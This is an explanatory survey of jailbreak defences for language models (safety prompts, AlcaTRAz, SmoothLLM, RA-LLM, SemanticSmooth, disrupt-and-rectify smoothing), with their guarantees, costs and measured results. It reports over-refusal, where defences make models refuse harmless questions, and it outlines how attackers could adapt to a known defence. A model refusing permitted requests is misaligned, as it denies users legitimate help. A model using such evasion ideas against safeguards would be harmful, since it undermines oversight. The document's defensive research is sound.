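The added text lengthens every prompt. RPO's string has exactly 20 tokens. The other figures are estimates based on about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

| Added text | Extra input tokens |
|---|---|
| DPP's sentence for Llama-2 | about 15 |
| RPO | 20 |
| Self-reminder | about 50 |
| One refusal example of average length in Helm and colleagues' set | about 260 |
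| Goal prioritisation | about 700 |

Input tokens are fairly cheap, and serving software can often reuse its computation for fixed text at the start of the input, but it has to process any text after the user's prompt again each time. Goal prioritisation costs more because the model also has to write an analysis before each answer.

For ordinary users, the larger drawback is likely to be a more cautious model. The instruction accompanies every request, including harmless ones such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble that question. The average refusal rate was 24% with no defence, 36% with goal prioritisation and 51% with self-reminders. Llama-2-7B refused 80% of the prompts with self-reminders. GPT-4's refusal rate rose much less, from 17% with no defence to 20%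 with self-reminders and 24% with goal prioritisation.

A safety instruction can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Xie and colleagues tested self-reminders on 12 language benchmarks and found little change on most. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, came on a task where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They suggest the reminder made ChatGPT choose the neutral option too often. The score rose by almost three points on another task, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

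Goal prioritisation shortened Llama-2-7B's answers to AlpacaEval instructions from about 460 words to 220 and lowered its win rate from 88% to 74%. Part of the drop in win rate may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers. Xiong and colleagues measured a far larger drop on the same model, from 81% to 34%. Much of the difference may come from the prompts. Xiong and colleagues used a version close to the standard one, while Zhang and colleagues wrote a special version for Llama that warns against being overly conservative.

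RPO had a smaller effect on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, GPT-4's score fell from 9.3 to 9.2 and Vicuna's from 6.6 to 6.0. The model sometimes commented on the odd string that RPO adds to the end of the prompt, mainly when the user's question was short. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the string only to longer prompts, but a short jailbreak would then reach the model without it.

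Helm and colleagues found that refusal examples made models answer fewer harmless prompts, which contradicts Wei and colleagues' argument that such examples avoid the false alarms of filters. Models answered 73% of 100 harmless prompts without the examples and 41% with them, according to the keyword judge. The model judge found a drop from 68% to 47%. These prompts came from a collection of jailbreak attacks, so the drop might be smaller for everyday questions. But on attacks that hadn't been used for tuning, the drop in harmful answers was about as large as the drop in harmless ones, which suggests that the examples mostly made the models refuse more of everything.

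## AlcaTRAz: one learned rewrite of each prompt

AlcaTRAz (Anchored Tree-Rule defense Against jailbreaks) inserts punctuation into the user's prompt but adds no safety instructions. The target model answers the altered prompt once. Reš and colleagues at Brno University of Technology and Red Hat published it in September 2026. They tested it on both attacks and harmless questions, so their study is a fairly direct test of whether a single black-box rewrite can stop jailbreaks without making ordinary answers worse.

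The idea relies on the fact that many jailbreaks depend on exact wording or formatting. Small changes can stop them working, whereas a plain question usually keeps its meaning with a few stray symbols in it.

### The rule tree

An AlcaTRAz rule is a small tree. Each node picks a token in the prompt, called an anchor, and inserts characters before it, after it or on both sides. The rule never deletes or replaces the user's text. The inserted characters come from a fixed list of keyboard punctuation, such as brackets, slashes and semicolons. Nearly every modern tokenizer can represent these characters, so the same rule can run in front of different models.

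Each anchor is a fraction of the prompt's length. For a fraction $r$ and a prompt of $n$ tokens, the anchor is token number $\lfloor rn \rfloor$, so a fraction of 0.25 picks a token about a quarter of the way through a prompt of any length. Anchors have to be at least four tokens apart, and they normally stay out of the first and last 5% of the prompt. The rule also has a length budget, which limits the added tokens to

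$$B = \max\{1, \lfloor 0.6\,n \rfloor\}.$$

The question "How do I get candle wax out of a wool rug?" has 12 tokens if each word and the question mark count as one token each. An invented rule with anchors at 0.25 and 0.75 would pick tokens 3 and 9, counting from 0, which are "get" and "wool". If the rule puts square brackets around the first and a slash and a semicolon after the second, the target model receives "How do I [get] candle wax out of a wool/; rug?" This adds about four tokens, within the budget of seven.

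The rule involves no chance, so the same prompt always gets the same punctuation.

### The genetic search

Reš and colleagues found their rule with genetic programming, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. It suits this problem because the changes to the text are discrete and the defender can't see the target's gradients. The search works as follows:

1. The program creates 50 random rules.
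2. It applies every rule to 230 harmful prompts and sends the altered prompts to the target model. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it meets the harmful request.
3. It draws three rules at random, keeps the best as a parent, and repeats this to get more parents. It then swaps branches between some of them and randomly changes some anchors, operations and characters. If a new rule exceeds the budget or puts anchors too close together, the program repairs it.
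4. It carries the two best rules over unchanged and returns to step 2, for 105 generations in all.

Let $h_i(\mathcal{R})$ be the judge's score for the target's answer to harmful prompt $i$ after rule $\mathcal{R}$ has altered it, and let $\ell_i(\mathcal{R})$ be the fraction by which the rule lengthens that prompt, measured in tokens. The search looks for the rule

$$\mathcal{R}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{230} \big[\, h_i(\mathcal{R}) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\mathcal{R}) \,\big].$$

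In words, the best rule is the one that gives the lowest total harmfulness, with a penalty for making prompts longer.

The penalty is very weak. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.01, so a rule that lengthened every prompt by the full 60% would lose only 0.006 points per prompt, when harmfulness is scored from 0 to 10. In practice, the changes stay small almost entirely because of the fixed budget.

The formula doesn't measure performance on harmless prompts, so a rule that made the target answer everything with nonsense would score almost perfectly. Reš and colleagues left harmless prompts out because including them would have required extra target calls for every candidate rule. They expected the budget to protect ordinary questions and checked afterwards whether it had.

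The 230 training prompts came from only ten harmful requests, one from each category of CySecBench, a collection of requests about cybersecurity. Each request appeared once in its plain form and once under each of 22 attack types. *A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kaška, 2026), a master's thesis on AlcaTRAz, reports that the search used a single target model and that the rule then worked on others with quite different tokenizers.

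### Results on 33 models

Reš and colleagues tested the finished rule on 33 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters. They used 1,120 harmful requests that weren't in the training set, 500 from CySecBench and 620 from two broader collections. Each request again appeared in plain form and under the same 22 attack types, which gave 25,760 prompts per model. The harmless set was 1,120 short questions from Quora.

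The judge, Gemma 3 12B, scored all the answers. For harmful prompts, 0 means no answer or an unrelated one, and 10 means full compliance. For harmless questions, 10 means a complete and direct answer, so higher scores are better.

The study compares AlcaTRAz with the defences RA-LLM, goal prioritisation and Llama Guard. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) introduced RA-LLM in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. It removes random tokens from copies of a prompt and refuses the prompt if the target refuses too many of those copies. Goal prioritisation is the prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness, and Llama Guard is a guard model from Meta.

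| Defence | Mean harmful score | Harmful scores of 8–10 | Harmful scores of 0–2 | Mean harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 40.2% | 8.28 |
| Goal prioritisation | 5.98 | 54.8% | 31.9% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 93.3% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz cut the mean harmful score by about a third and nearly halved the share of answers in the top band. But more than a quarter of the harmful prompts still got a complete or nearly complete answer, which is far too many for a service that relies on this defence alone.

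The most common harmful score fell from 10 to 2. Reš and colleagues call a 2 a near-refusal, but on their scale it means an answer with barely any relevance or usefulness. A confused reply to a garbled prompt would also fit that description, so the rule may sometimes work by making the prompt hard to understand.

The effect varied by attack type. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for attacks written in a cipher, from 9 to 3 for attacks that cite a fake authority, and only from 10 to 8 for optimised strings found by random search.

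On harmless questions, the mean score dropped by 0.27 points, or about 3%. That average could mean that about one question in 32 got a useless reply scoring zero, or that every answer got slightly worse, which few users would notice. In *Evolving Robust Defenses*, a student paper on the same defence, Kaška puts the "benign-response ratio" at 87.8% with AlcaTRAz, which differs by no more than 1.1 points from the result without a defence. This agrees with the small drop, though Kaška also worked on the main study.

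### Combining safety and usefulness

To rank the defences, Reš and colleagues add the drop in the harmful score to the change in the harmless score:

$$S = \left(J^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{none}} - J^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{defended}}\right) + \left(J^{\text{harmless}}_{\text{defended}} - J^{\text{harmless}}_{\text{none}}\right)$$

The means in the table give these values:

| Defence | Drop in harmful score | Change in harmless score | $S$ |
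|---|---|---|---|
| AlcaTRAz | 2.17 | −0.27 | 1.90 |
| RA-LLM | 1.13 | −0.34 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard | 5.35 | −7.52 | −2.17 |
| Goal prioritisation | 0.67 | −2.92 | −2.25 |

Using no defence would score 0. Refusing every prompt would score $6.65 - 8.62 = -1.97$, slightly better than Llama Guard or goal prioritisation.

The formula weights safety and usefulness equally, which is only a convention. AlcaTRAz beats RA-LLM and goal prioritisation on both measures, so it would rank above them under any weights. Llama Guard would overtake it if safety counted more than about 2.3 times as much as usefulness.

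Reš and colleagues also calculated $S$ for each combination of model and attack type. AlcaTRAz had the highest value in 73.4% of combinations, RA-LLM in 23.5% and goal prioritisation in 3.0%. Llama Guard almost never came first. RA-LLM did better than AlcaTRAz on most models for four of the 22 attack types, including the random-search strings.

Some of the baseline results look odd. Llama Guard's harmless score of 1.10 would fit a model that blocked about 87% of the Quora questions and left the rest unchanged. Such a guard model would be useless in a chatbot, so a problem with the set-up seems more likely than a general flaw in the model. Reš and colleagues say the result may depend on thresholds and implementation choices, and they don't generalise it beyond their tests. Similarly, Prompt Guard 2 blocked every safe prompt in one study but hardly affected ordinary answers in another.

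With RA-LLM, the share of harmful answers in the top band rose slightly, from 49.8% to 52.7%, even though the mean score fell. In Cao and colleagues' version, RA-LLM returns either the target's ordinary answer or a refusal, so it shouldn't produce new high-scoring answers. Random variation between runs or a different implementation might explain the rise. RA-LLM did much better in Cao and colleagues' own tests, where it cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 from 82% to 8%. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

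Goal prioritisation's weak result is less surprising. Zhang and colleagues had already found that it helped small models much less than GPT-4, and no model in this study had more than 35 billion parameters.

### Paying once or on every prompt

At run time, AlcaTRAz costs almost nothing beyond the extra input tokens. The main expense is the search, with its 1.2 million or so target calls, while a ten-copy vote such as SmoothLLM makes nine extra target calls on every prompt. Counting target calls alone, the two draw level after

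$$\frac{1{,}207{,}500}{9} \approx 134{,}000 \text{ prompts.}$$

A service with 10,000 prompts a day would reach that point in about two weeks, but one with 100 prompts a day would take more than three and a half years. The vote might therefore be cheaper for a small service that had to run its own search.

The break-even point doubles if one also counts the search's judge calls, and halves if 53 generations would have been enough. Reš and colleagues set the number of generations in advance as a computing budget and didn't test whether fewer would be enough.

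If the defender had to repeat the search every month, a service with fewer than 134,000 prompts a month would make more target calls with AlcaTRAz than with the vote. But the rule works on models that weren't part of the search, so one organisation could run it and share the resulting rule. A widely shared rule would be easier for attackers to study.

Counting calls can also overstate how much computation a multi-query defence uses. RA-LLM makes up to 20 extra calls per prompt by default, but it stops each after about ten tokens, because a refusal usually shows in the first few words. It also stops checking once enough copies have produced refusals. Cao and colleagues found that response time rose by 18% on Vicuna and 12% on Guanaco. If the extra work amounts to a fifth of a normal call, AlcaTRAz would have to handle about six million prompts before it saved as much computation over RA-LLM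 as its search used. However, Cao and colleagues timed attack prompts. The overhead on ordinary traffic is probably higher, because a harmless prompt would usually go through all 20 checks.

None of these figures accounts for how much protection each defence gives. Reš and colleagues didn't test SmoothLLM because they considered its character changes too similar to their own method.

### Whether the search was necessary

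The study shows that a learned rule can work, but not that it works better than random punctuation. Reš and colleagues say the "decisive missing experiment" is a comparison with random insertion, hand-designed rules and unsearched rule trees, all with the same budget. If random punctuation did equally well, the 1.2 million target calls would have been unnecessary.

Earlier results suggest the answer depends on the attack. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in an optimised string could cut its success rate below 1% on Vicuna and Llama-2. They knew where the string was and changed only that part, which a real defender couldn't do.

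Random changes do much less against fluent attacks. Pratap and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with random character replacements on six models and 100 fluent jailbreaks. The average ASR rose from 13.3% to 15.2%, and on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. AlcaTRAz lowered the scores of several attacks that rely on context rather than strange strings, so its choice of positions and characters may matter against such attacks. But the two studies used different prompts, judges and kinds of change, so this is only weak evidence that the search helps.

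The increase on Phi-4 also shows that altering a prompt can make a model less safe. Reš and colleagues occasionally saw a model refuse the original prompt but give some harmful help after AlcaTRAz had changed it.

A separate problem is that Gemma 3 12B judged the answers both during the search and in the final test. Reš and colleagues chose it from 15 open models because it agreed best with five human raters, but its scores still differed from theirs by an average of 1.4 points. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of answers, but a consistent bias would not, and over 105 generations the search could have found rules that exploit one. The harmless score is less exposed to this problem because the search never used it. Rescoring the answers with an independent judge could show how much of the drop in the harmful score is real.

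The test also used the same 22 attack types as the search. It shows that the rule works on new requests, including ones outside cybersecurity, but not that it works on new kinds of attack.

### Mathematics, code and long text

Short Quora questions are probably among the easiest prompts to keep intact, because they are mostly plain words and a model can guess the meaning even if a symbol is out of place. Reš and colleagues didn't test coding, long answers, multi-turn conversations, other languages or over-refusal sets such as XSTest.

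Punctuation can matter much more in those tasks. AlcaTRAz's character list includes the minus sign, the equals sign and brackets. A minus sign in front of a number changes a sum, and a stray bracket can stop a program from running. If someone asks a chatbot to debug a script or proofread a text, it might correctly explain an error that the defence had inserted.

In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) measured how random punctuation affects models' accuracy on school mathematics problems. They added marks equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words and tested eight models with up to eight billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, fell by an average of 2.6 points at the lowest level and 8.3 points at the highest. At the highest level, Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to 77% and Gemma 2 from 50% to 36%. Their punctuation was random and came from only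 six marks, so AlcaTRAz's rule might do less damage or more. Even so, the drop of 0.27 points on Quora questions doesn't show how the rule would affect accuracy on mathematics.

Perturbing characters may reduce accuracy more on long prompts than on short ones. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, studied a way to discourage cheating in online exams by hiding an invisible character after every visible one. This cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy on GSM8K from 96% to 58%. With irrelevant background text added before each problem, accuracy stayed at about 96% without the hidden characters but fell as low as 22% with them. Visible symbols generally did more damage than invisible ones, and larger models in the same family were affected less than smaller ones. The noise was far denser than AlcaTRAz's budget allows, so these results don't predict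 its effect, but they are a good reason to test it on long documents.

### Attackers who know the rule

The study covered only attackers unaware of the defence. An attacker who had the rule could apply it to their own prompts and search for one that worked after the change. Because the rule always makes the same changes, they wouldn't have to allow for chance, as they would with a defence that alters each copy at random.

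Random search held up best against AlcaTRAz of all the attack types, and an attacker could easily rerun it with the rule in place. Reš and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend AlcaTRAz only as one of several layers of defence.

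## SmoothLLM: voting over many altered copies

Unlike AlcaTRAz, SmoothLLM changes characters at random, so an attacker can't predict the changes. A random change may miss the part of the prompt that makes the attack work, so SmoothLLM alters several copies and takes a vote.

SmoothLLM is based on randomised smoothing, which protects image classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of an image and keeping the label the classifier gives most often. Robey and colleagues adapted the method to language models after finding that optimised attack strings often stop working when a few of their characters change.

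### How the vote works

SmoothLLM has two main settings, the number of copies $N$ and the percentage of characters to change, $q$. It handles a prompt as follows:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. It changes $q$% of the characters in each copy, choosing new ones at random from 100 printable characters. A "swap" replaces characters scattered through the prompt, a "patch" replaces one continuous run, and an "insertion" adds characters without removing any.
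3. The target model answers every copy.
4. A judge marks each answer 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't.
5. If more than half of the answers have a 1, the result of the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise it is "safe", so a tie counts as safe.
6. The user gets one answer, chosen at random from those that agree with the vote.

The question "How do I get candle wax out of a wool rug?" has 42 characters, so swapping with $q = 10$ changes four of them. One copy might read "How do I g%t candle wax ouK of a w!ol r4g?" The other copies would have different typos.

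In the last step, if most copies jailbreak the model, the user gets a harmful answer that the judge has already flagged. Refusing at that point seems safer, but whether it is practical depends on the judge. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases gives a 1 to any answer without such a phrase, including good advice about the rug, so refusing after every "jailbreak" vote would block most harmless questions.

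### The chance that the vote stops an attack

Robey and colleagues calculate this chance for attacks that add a string $S$ to a harmful request $G$. They assume that the string is $k$-unstable, which means that it works if fewer than $k$ of its characters change and fails if $k$ or more change. If $S'$ is the altered string and $d_H(S, S')$ is the number of positions where the two differ, the assumption is

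$$\mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}([G; S'])\big) = 0 \iff d_H(S, S') \ge k.$$

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so the number of safe copies behaves like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. The chance of exactly $t$ safe copies is

$$P_t = \binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

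The vote comes out safe if at least half of the copies are safe. Adding up those cases gives the defence success probability (DSP):

$$\mathrm{DSP} = \sum_{t \ge N/2} P_t$$

| Number of copies | DSP if $\alpha = 0.8$ | DSP if $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.367 |

Two copies do better than three because a tie counts as safe. One safe answer is therefore enough with two copies, while two are needed with three.

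Apart from this effect, adding copies helps only if $\alpha$ is above one half, so the change made to each copy must be strong enough to stop the attack more than half the time. If a single copy stops the attack 40% of the time, ten copies stop it slightly less often than one.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many changes land in the attack string. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the string, and SmoothLLM swaps $M$ characters. The chance that exactly $i$ of the swaps fall in the string is

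$$h_i = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i} \Big/ \binom{m}{M}.$$

An altered copy fails to jailbreak the model if at least $k$ swaps fall in the string. Ignoring the 1% chance that a new character is the same as the old one, this gives

$$\alpha \approx \sum_{i \ge k} h_i.$$

In Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the string. If such a string fails after five changes, then:

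- With $q = 5$, SmoothLLM swaps eight characters, about 4.6 of them in the string on average. This gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.53, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack 69% of the time.
- With $q = 10$, it swaps 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. This raises $\alpha$ to about 0.99, and the vote almost never fails.

In this example, doubling the number of changes helps far more than adding copies would, and it requires no extra computation. But it makes harmless questions harder to read.

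### When the assumption fails

Real attack strings don't stop working at an exact number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often optimised strings and automated rewrites still worked on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B as more characters changed. Attack success fell gradually. For swaps in optimised strings on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

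which levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero.

They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A string is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if it works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. The lower bound on $\alpha$ is then the sum above multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a company accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5% and wants the vote to stop at least 95% of attacks. According to the fitted curve, this needs six changes in the string. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character string and 10% of characters swapped, $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, but by their formula two would stop more than 99% of such attacks.

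The company would have to measure $\varepsilon$ again for each model and each kind of attack. It can't do that for attacks nobody has invented yet, so the guarantee covers only attacks like those it has measured.

The formula also applies to one prompt at a time. If 80% of attacks always fail after the changes and the other 20% always work, the average $\alpha$ is 0.8, as in the table, but the attack success rate stays at 20% however many copies vote.

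Fluent jailbreaks probably belong to that second group. A role-play prompt has no fragile string, and the story is still readable when a few letters are wrong. If the target would comply with such a prompt, $\alpha$ is close to zero. Pratap and colleagues argue that the vote then repeats what the undefended model would have done, which fits SmoothLLM's weaker results in later tests.

Changing many more characters can make a prompt unintelligible to the model. When Robey and colleagues raised $q$ to 20 and used four copies or fewer, the measured attack success rate was sometimes higher than with a smaller $q$. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and their judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak. These replies were harmless, but someone who asked an ordinary question about a wool rug might also get one instead of an answer.

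### The original results

Robey and colleagues ran their main tests on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, now mostly of historical interest. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the success rate of attacks using optimised strings fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both.

They also compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter on prompts from automated rewriting, using ten copies and changing 5% of the characters.

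| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM did better than the filter against fluent prompts on every model, although its mathematical argument doesn't cover them. Nearly half of these prompts still worked on Vicuna, versus 1% of optimised strings in the same comparison.

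The usual search for attack strings needs gradients, which can't be computed through SmoothLLM's random changes and vote. So for their adaptive test, Robey and colleagues built a stand-in that changes tokens instead of characters, tuned strings against it and tried them on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ones tuned on the undefended model. This is evidence that SmoothLLM resists one kind of search, but an attacker could also rewrite prompts in fluent language, which doesn't require gradients.

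Robey and colleagues point out that the search makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while SmoothLLM usually makes 20 or fewer to defend against it. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker runs the search once per string and may be able to reuse the result. The defender has to make the extra queries for every prompt, and most prompts on an ordinary service are harmless.

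The effect on harmless questions was large. The table shows Llama 2's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests when 5% of characters were changed. PIQA has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, and OpenBookQA has four-option questions about elementary science.

| Setting | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 33.8% |
| Patches, 2 copies | 58.0% | 28.6% |
| Patches, 20 copies | 70.3% | 25.6% |
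| Swaps, 2 copies | 55.1% | 24.8% |
| Swaps, 20 copies | 64.3% | 24.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

On OpenBookQA, Llama 2 scored only about nine points above guessing without the defence, and it lost nearly all of that advantage with 20 copies. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores with and without the defence as particularly close on this benchmark.

With two copies, SmoothLLM stops most optimised strings for one extra call, but that result comes from swapping 10% of the characters. Even at 5%, Llama 2 with two copies scored barely above chance on PIQA.

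### Answering the unaltered prompt

Most of this damage occurs because the user gets an answer to a garbled question. Robey and colleagues tried a variant that uses the altered copies only to decide whether the prompt is safe. If the prompt passes, the target answers the original version, so typos can still cause a wrong decision about safety but no longer spoil the answer. On IFEval, the variant was as accurate as the undefended model at every level of change they tested. It needs one more call to the target.

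It also raises the threshold for a "jailbreak" result, requiring all $N$ copies to jailbreak the model. The attack success rate for optimised strings was between 0% and 2% on four models, about the same as with ordinary SmoothLLM.

However, the written description doesn't explain how the method handles an attack that the typos have broken. The vote comes out safe, as it does for a harmless question, but sending the original prompt to the target would then restore the working attack. The low attack success rates suggest that the code avoided this somehow. A safer rule is to answer the original prompt only if the target answered most of the altered copies, and to refuse if it refused many of them. RA-LLM and disrupt-and-rectify smoothing both follow this rule.

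### RA-LLM: removing random tokens

RA-LLM, the defence that came second to AlcaTRAz in Reš and colleagues' ranking, uses the target model's refusals to detect attacks. Cao and colleagues reasoned that a safety-trained model will usually refuse a harmful request once part of the attack is missing.

1. The target answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. The program makes 20 copies and removes a random 30% of the tokens from each.
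3. The target starts to answer each copy, and the program checks the first ten or so tokens for a refusal phrase.
4. If more than 20% of the copies get a refusal, which means at least five of the 20, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the answer from step 1.

RA-LLM's low threshold makes it more sensitive than a majority vote. If each copy of an attack has a 40% chance of being refused, a majority vote over ten copies would stop the attack 37% of the time. RA-LLM needs only five refusals out of 20 copies, so it would stop the same attack 95% of the time.

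A low threshold also causes more false alarms. Removing a word can turn "Do you like apples?" into "Do you apples?", and the target may say it can't answer. If the target refused 10% of the copies of a harmless question, RA-LLM would block that question about 4% of the time. A ten-copy majority vote would block it about 0.2% of the time.

RA-LLM caused few measured false alarms on two of the three models. Vicuna-7B answered 98.7% of harmless questions with RA-LLM and 99.3% without it. GPT-3.5 stayed at 99.3%, and Guanaco-7B fell from 95.3% to 92.0%. This measure covers only refusals, but that limitation matters less for RA-LLM than for SmoothLLM, because any answer the user gets from RA-LLM is to the original question.

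RA-LLM cut the success rate of optimised strings from 98.7% to 10.7% on Vicuna and from 96.0% to 6.7% on Guanaco. Cao and colleagues found that it still worked well with 10 or 15 copies, so a defender could run fewer checks.

RA-LLM also has a proven guarantee, but its conditions are strict. If RA-LLM removes a share $p$ of the tokens, the harmful request must be at least $(1-p)/p$ times as long as the text the attacker adds, because otherwise a random removal can't delete all of the added text. At the default of 30%, the request must be 2.3 times as long as the addition. A 20-token attack string would need a request of at least 47 tokens, and most test requests are a single sentence. A long persona wrapped around a short request falls even further outside the guarantee. RA-LLM may still stop these attacks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

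Cao and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks:

- They repeated the attack string up to five times so that random removal would be less likely to break every copy. This lowered the attack's success from 11% to between 3% and 6%, because repetition also weakened it on the undefended model.
- They ran two automated attacks directly against the defended model. Neither found a working prompt, perhaps because RA-LLM always gives the same fixed refusal, which gives a search nothing to improve on.
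- They removed 30% of the tokens at each step of a gradient search, to look for a string that would survive removal. The search made no progress.

These are failures of particular search programs from 2023. Like SmoothLLM's adaptive test, they don't rule out a better search.

### SemanticSmooth: rewriting each copy

SemanticSmooth alters the copies with rewrites that should keep the meaning, instead of adding typos or removing words. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The target model rewrites the prompt itself, then answers ten rewritten copies. A judge marks the answers, and the user gets one that agrees with the majority.

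Each rewrite suits different prompts. Correcting the spelling breaks up a nonsense string but leaves a fluent story intact. Summarising may strip out the story, but it may also drop a detail from a harmless request. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose rewrites for each prompt, rewarding it when the target model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. The small model learned to use mostly summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts.

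The table gives their results for Vicuna-13B.

| Version | ASR, optimised strings | ASR, automated rewriting | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 18.7% |
| Spelling correction only | 14% | 52% | 42.9% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Random choice of rewrite | 8% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2% | 20% | 44.2% |

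Most of SemanticSmooth's benefit comes from learning which transformation to apply. When it chose at random, it was about as weak as SmoothLLM against automated rewriting attacks, and it lost 16 points on IFEval.

The training data included other IFEval prompts and the same two kinds of attack, which may have helped. But AlpacaEval wasn't in the training data, and Vicuna's win rate on it fell only from 86.9% to 84.4%. Llama 2's scores fell more. Its IFEval accuracy dropped from 44.7% to 31.1%, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 90.4% to 81.9%.

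SemanticSmooth has no formal guarantee. The binomial formula still describes the vote, but unlike with random swaps, there is no simple way to calculate $\alpha$ for a paraphrase.

A faithful rewrite can also preserve an attack. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts containing optimised strings. In 83 of them, the apparent nonsense became a readable instruction, such as a request for a certain tone or output format, and in the other 17 the string disappeared. People who saw one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrased prompts picked the prompt behind the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So these strings seem to carry some meaning for the model, and a paraphrase may preserve it.

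In their adaptive tests, Ji and colleagues let automated attacks search directly against the defended model.

| Target and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM with swaps | SemanticSmooth, learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, automated rewriting | 76% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5, automated rewriting | 52% | 36% | 20% |
| Llama 2, automated rewriting | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Vicuna, evolved hand-written prompts | 90% | 56% | 42% |
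| Llama 2, evolved hand-written prompts | 36% | 28% | 18% |

SemanticSmooth did better than SmoothLLM in every row, but a third or more of the attacks on Vicuna still worked.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

A 2026 method combines random damage with rewriting. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, argue that language models behave unpredictably on garbled text because they saw little of it in training. Their method garbles each copy to break the attack, then repairs it before the target has to answer it:

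1. The program changes random characters or words in ten copies of the prompt.
2. A model rewrites each damaged copy into normal text, using the same seven kinds of rewrite as SemanticSmooth.
3. The target answers the rewritten copies, and a judge decides whether each answer is an acceptance or a refusal.
4. If more than half are acceptances, the target answers the original prompt. Otherwise the user gets one of the refusals.

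Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't simply undo the damage, because the damage affects a few words while the repair rewrites the whole prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, optimised attack strings succeeded 10.3% of the time when the prompt was only damaged and 1.0% when it was also repaired.

Which kind of damage works better depends on the attack. With 10% damage, changing characters cut the success rate of optimised strings from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but cut that of automated rewriting only from 98% to between 72% and 78%. Changing words cut the success rate of optimised strings to between 17% and 26%, and that of automated rewriting to between 50% and 60%. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so the method chooses at random between changing characters and changing words.

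The table gives results for the version that learns which rewrite to use. In the adaptive test, the automated rewriting ran directly against the defended model.

| Target model | ASR, optimised strings | ASR, automated rewriting | Same, adaptive | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 22% | 38.1% → 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 2% | 36.6% → 33.6% |
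| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% → 1% | 32% → 10% | 12% | 61.6% → 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 12% | 16% | 63.2% → 61.2% |

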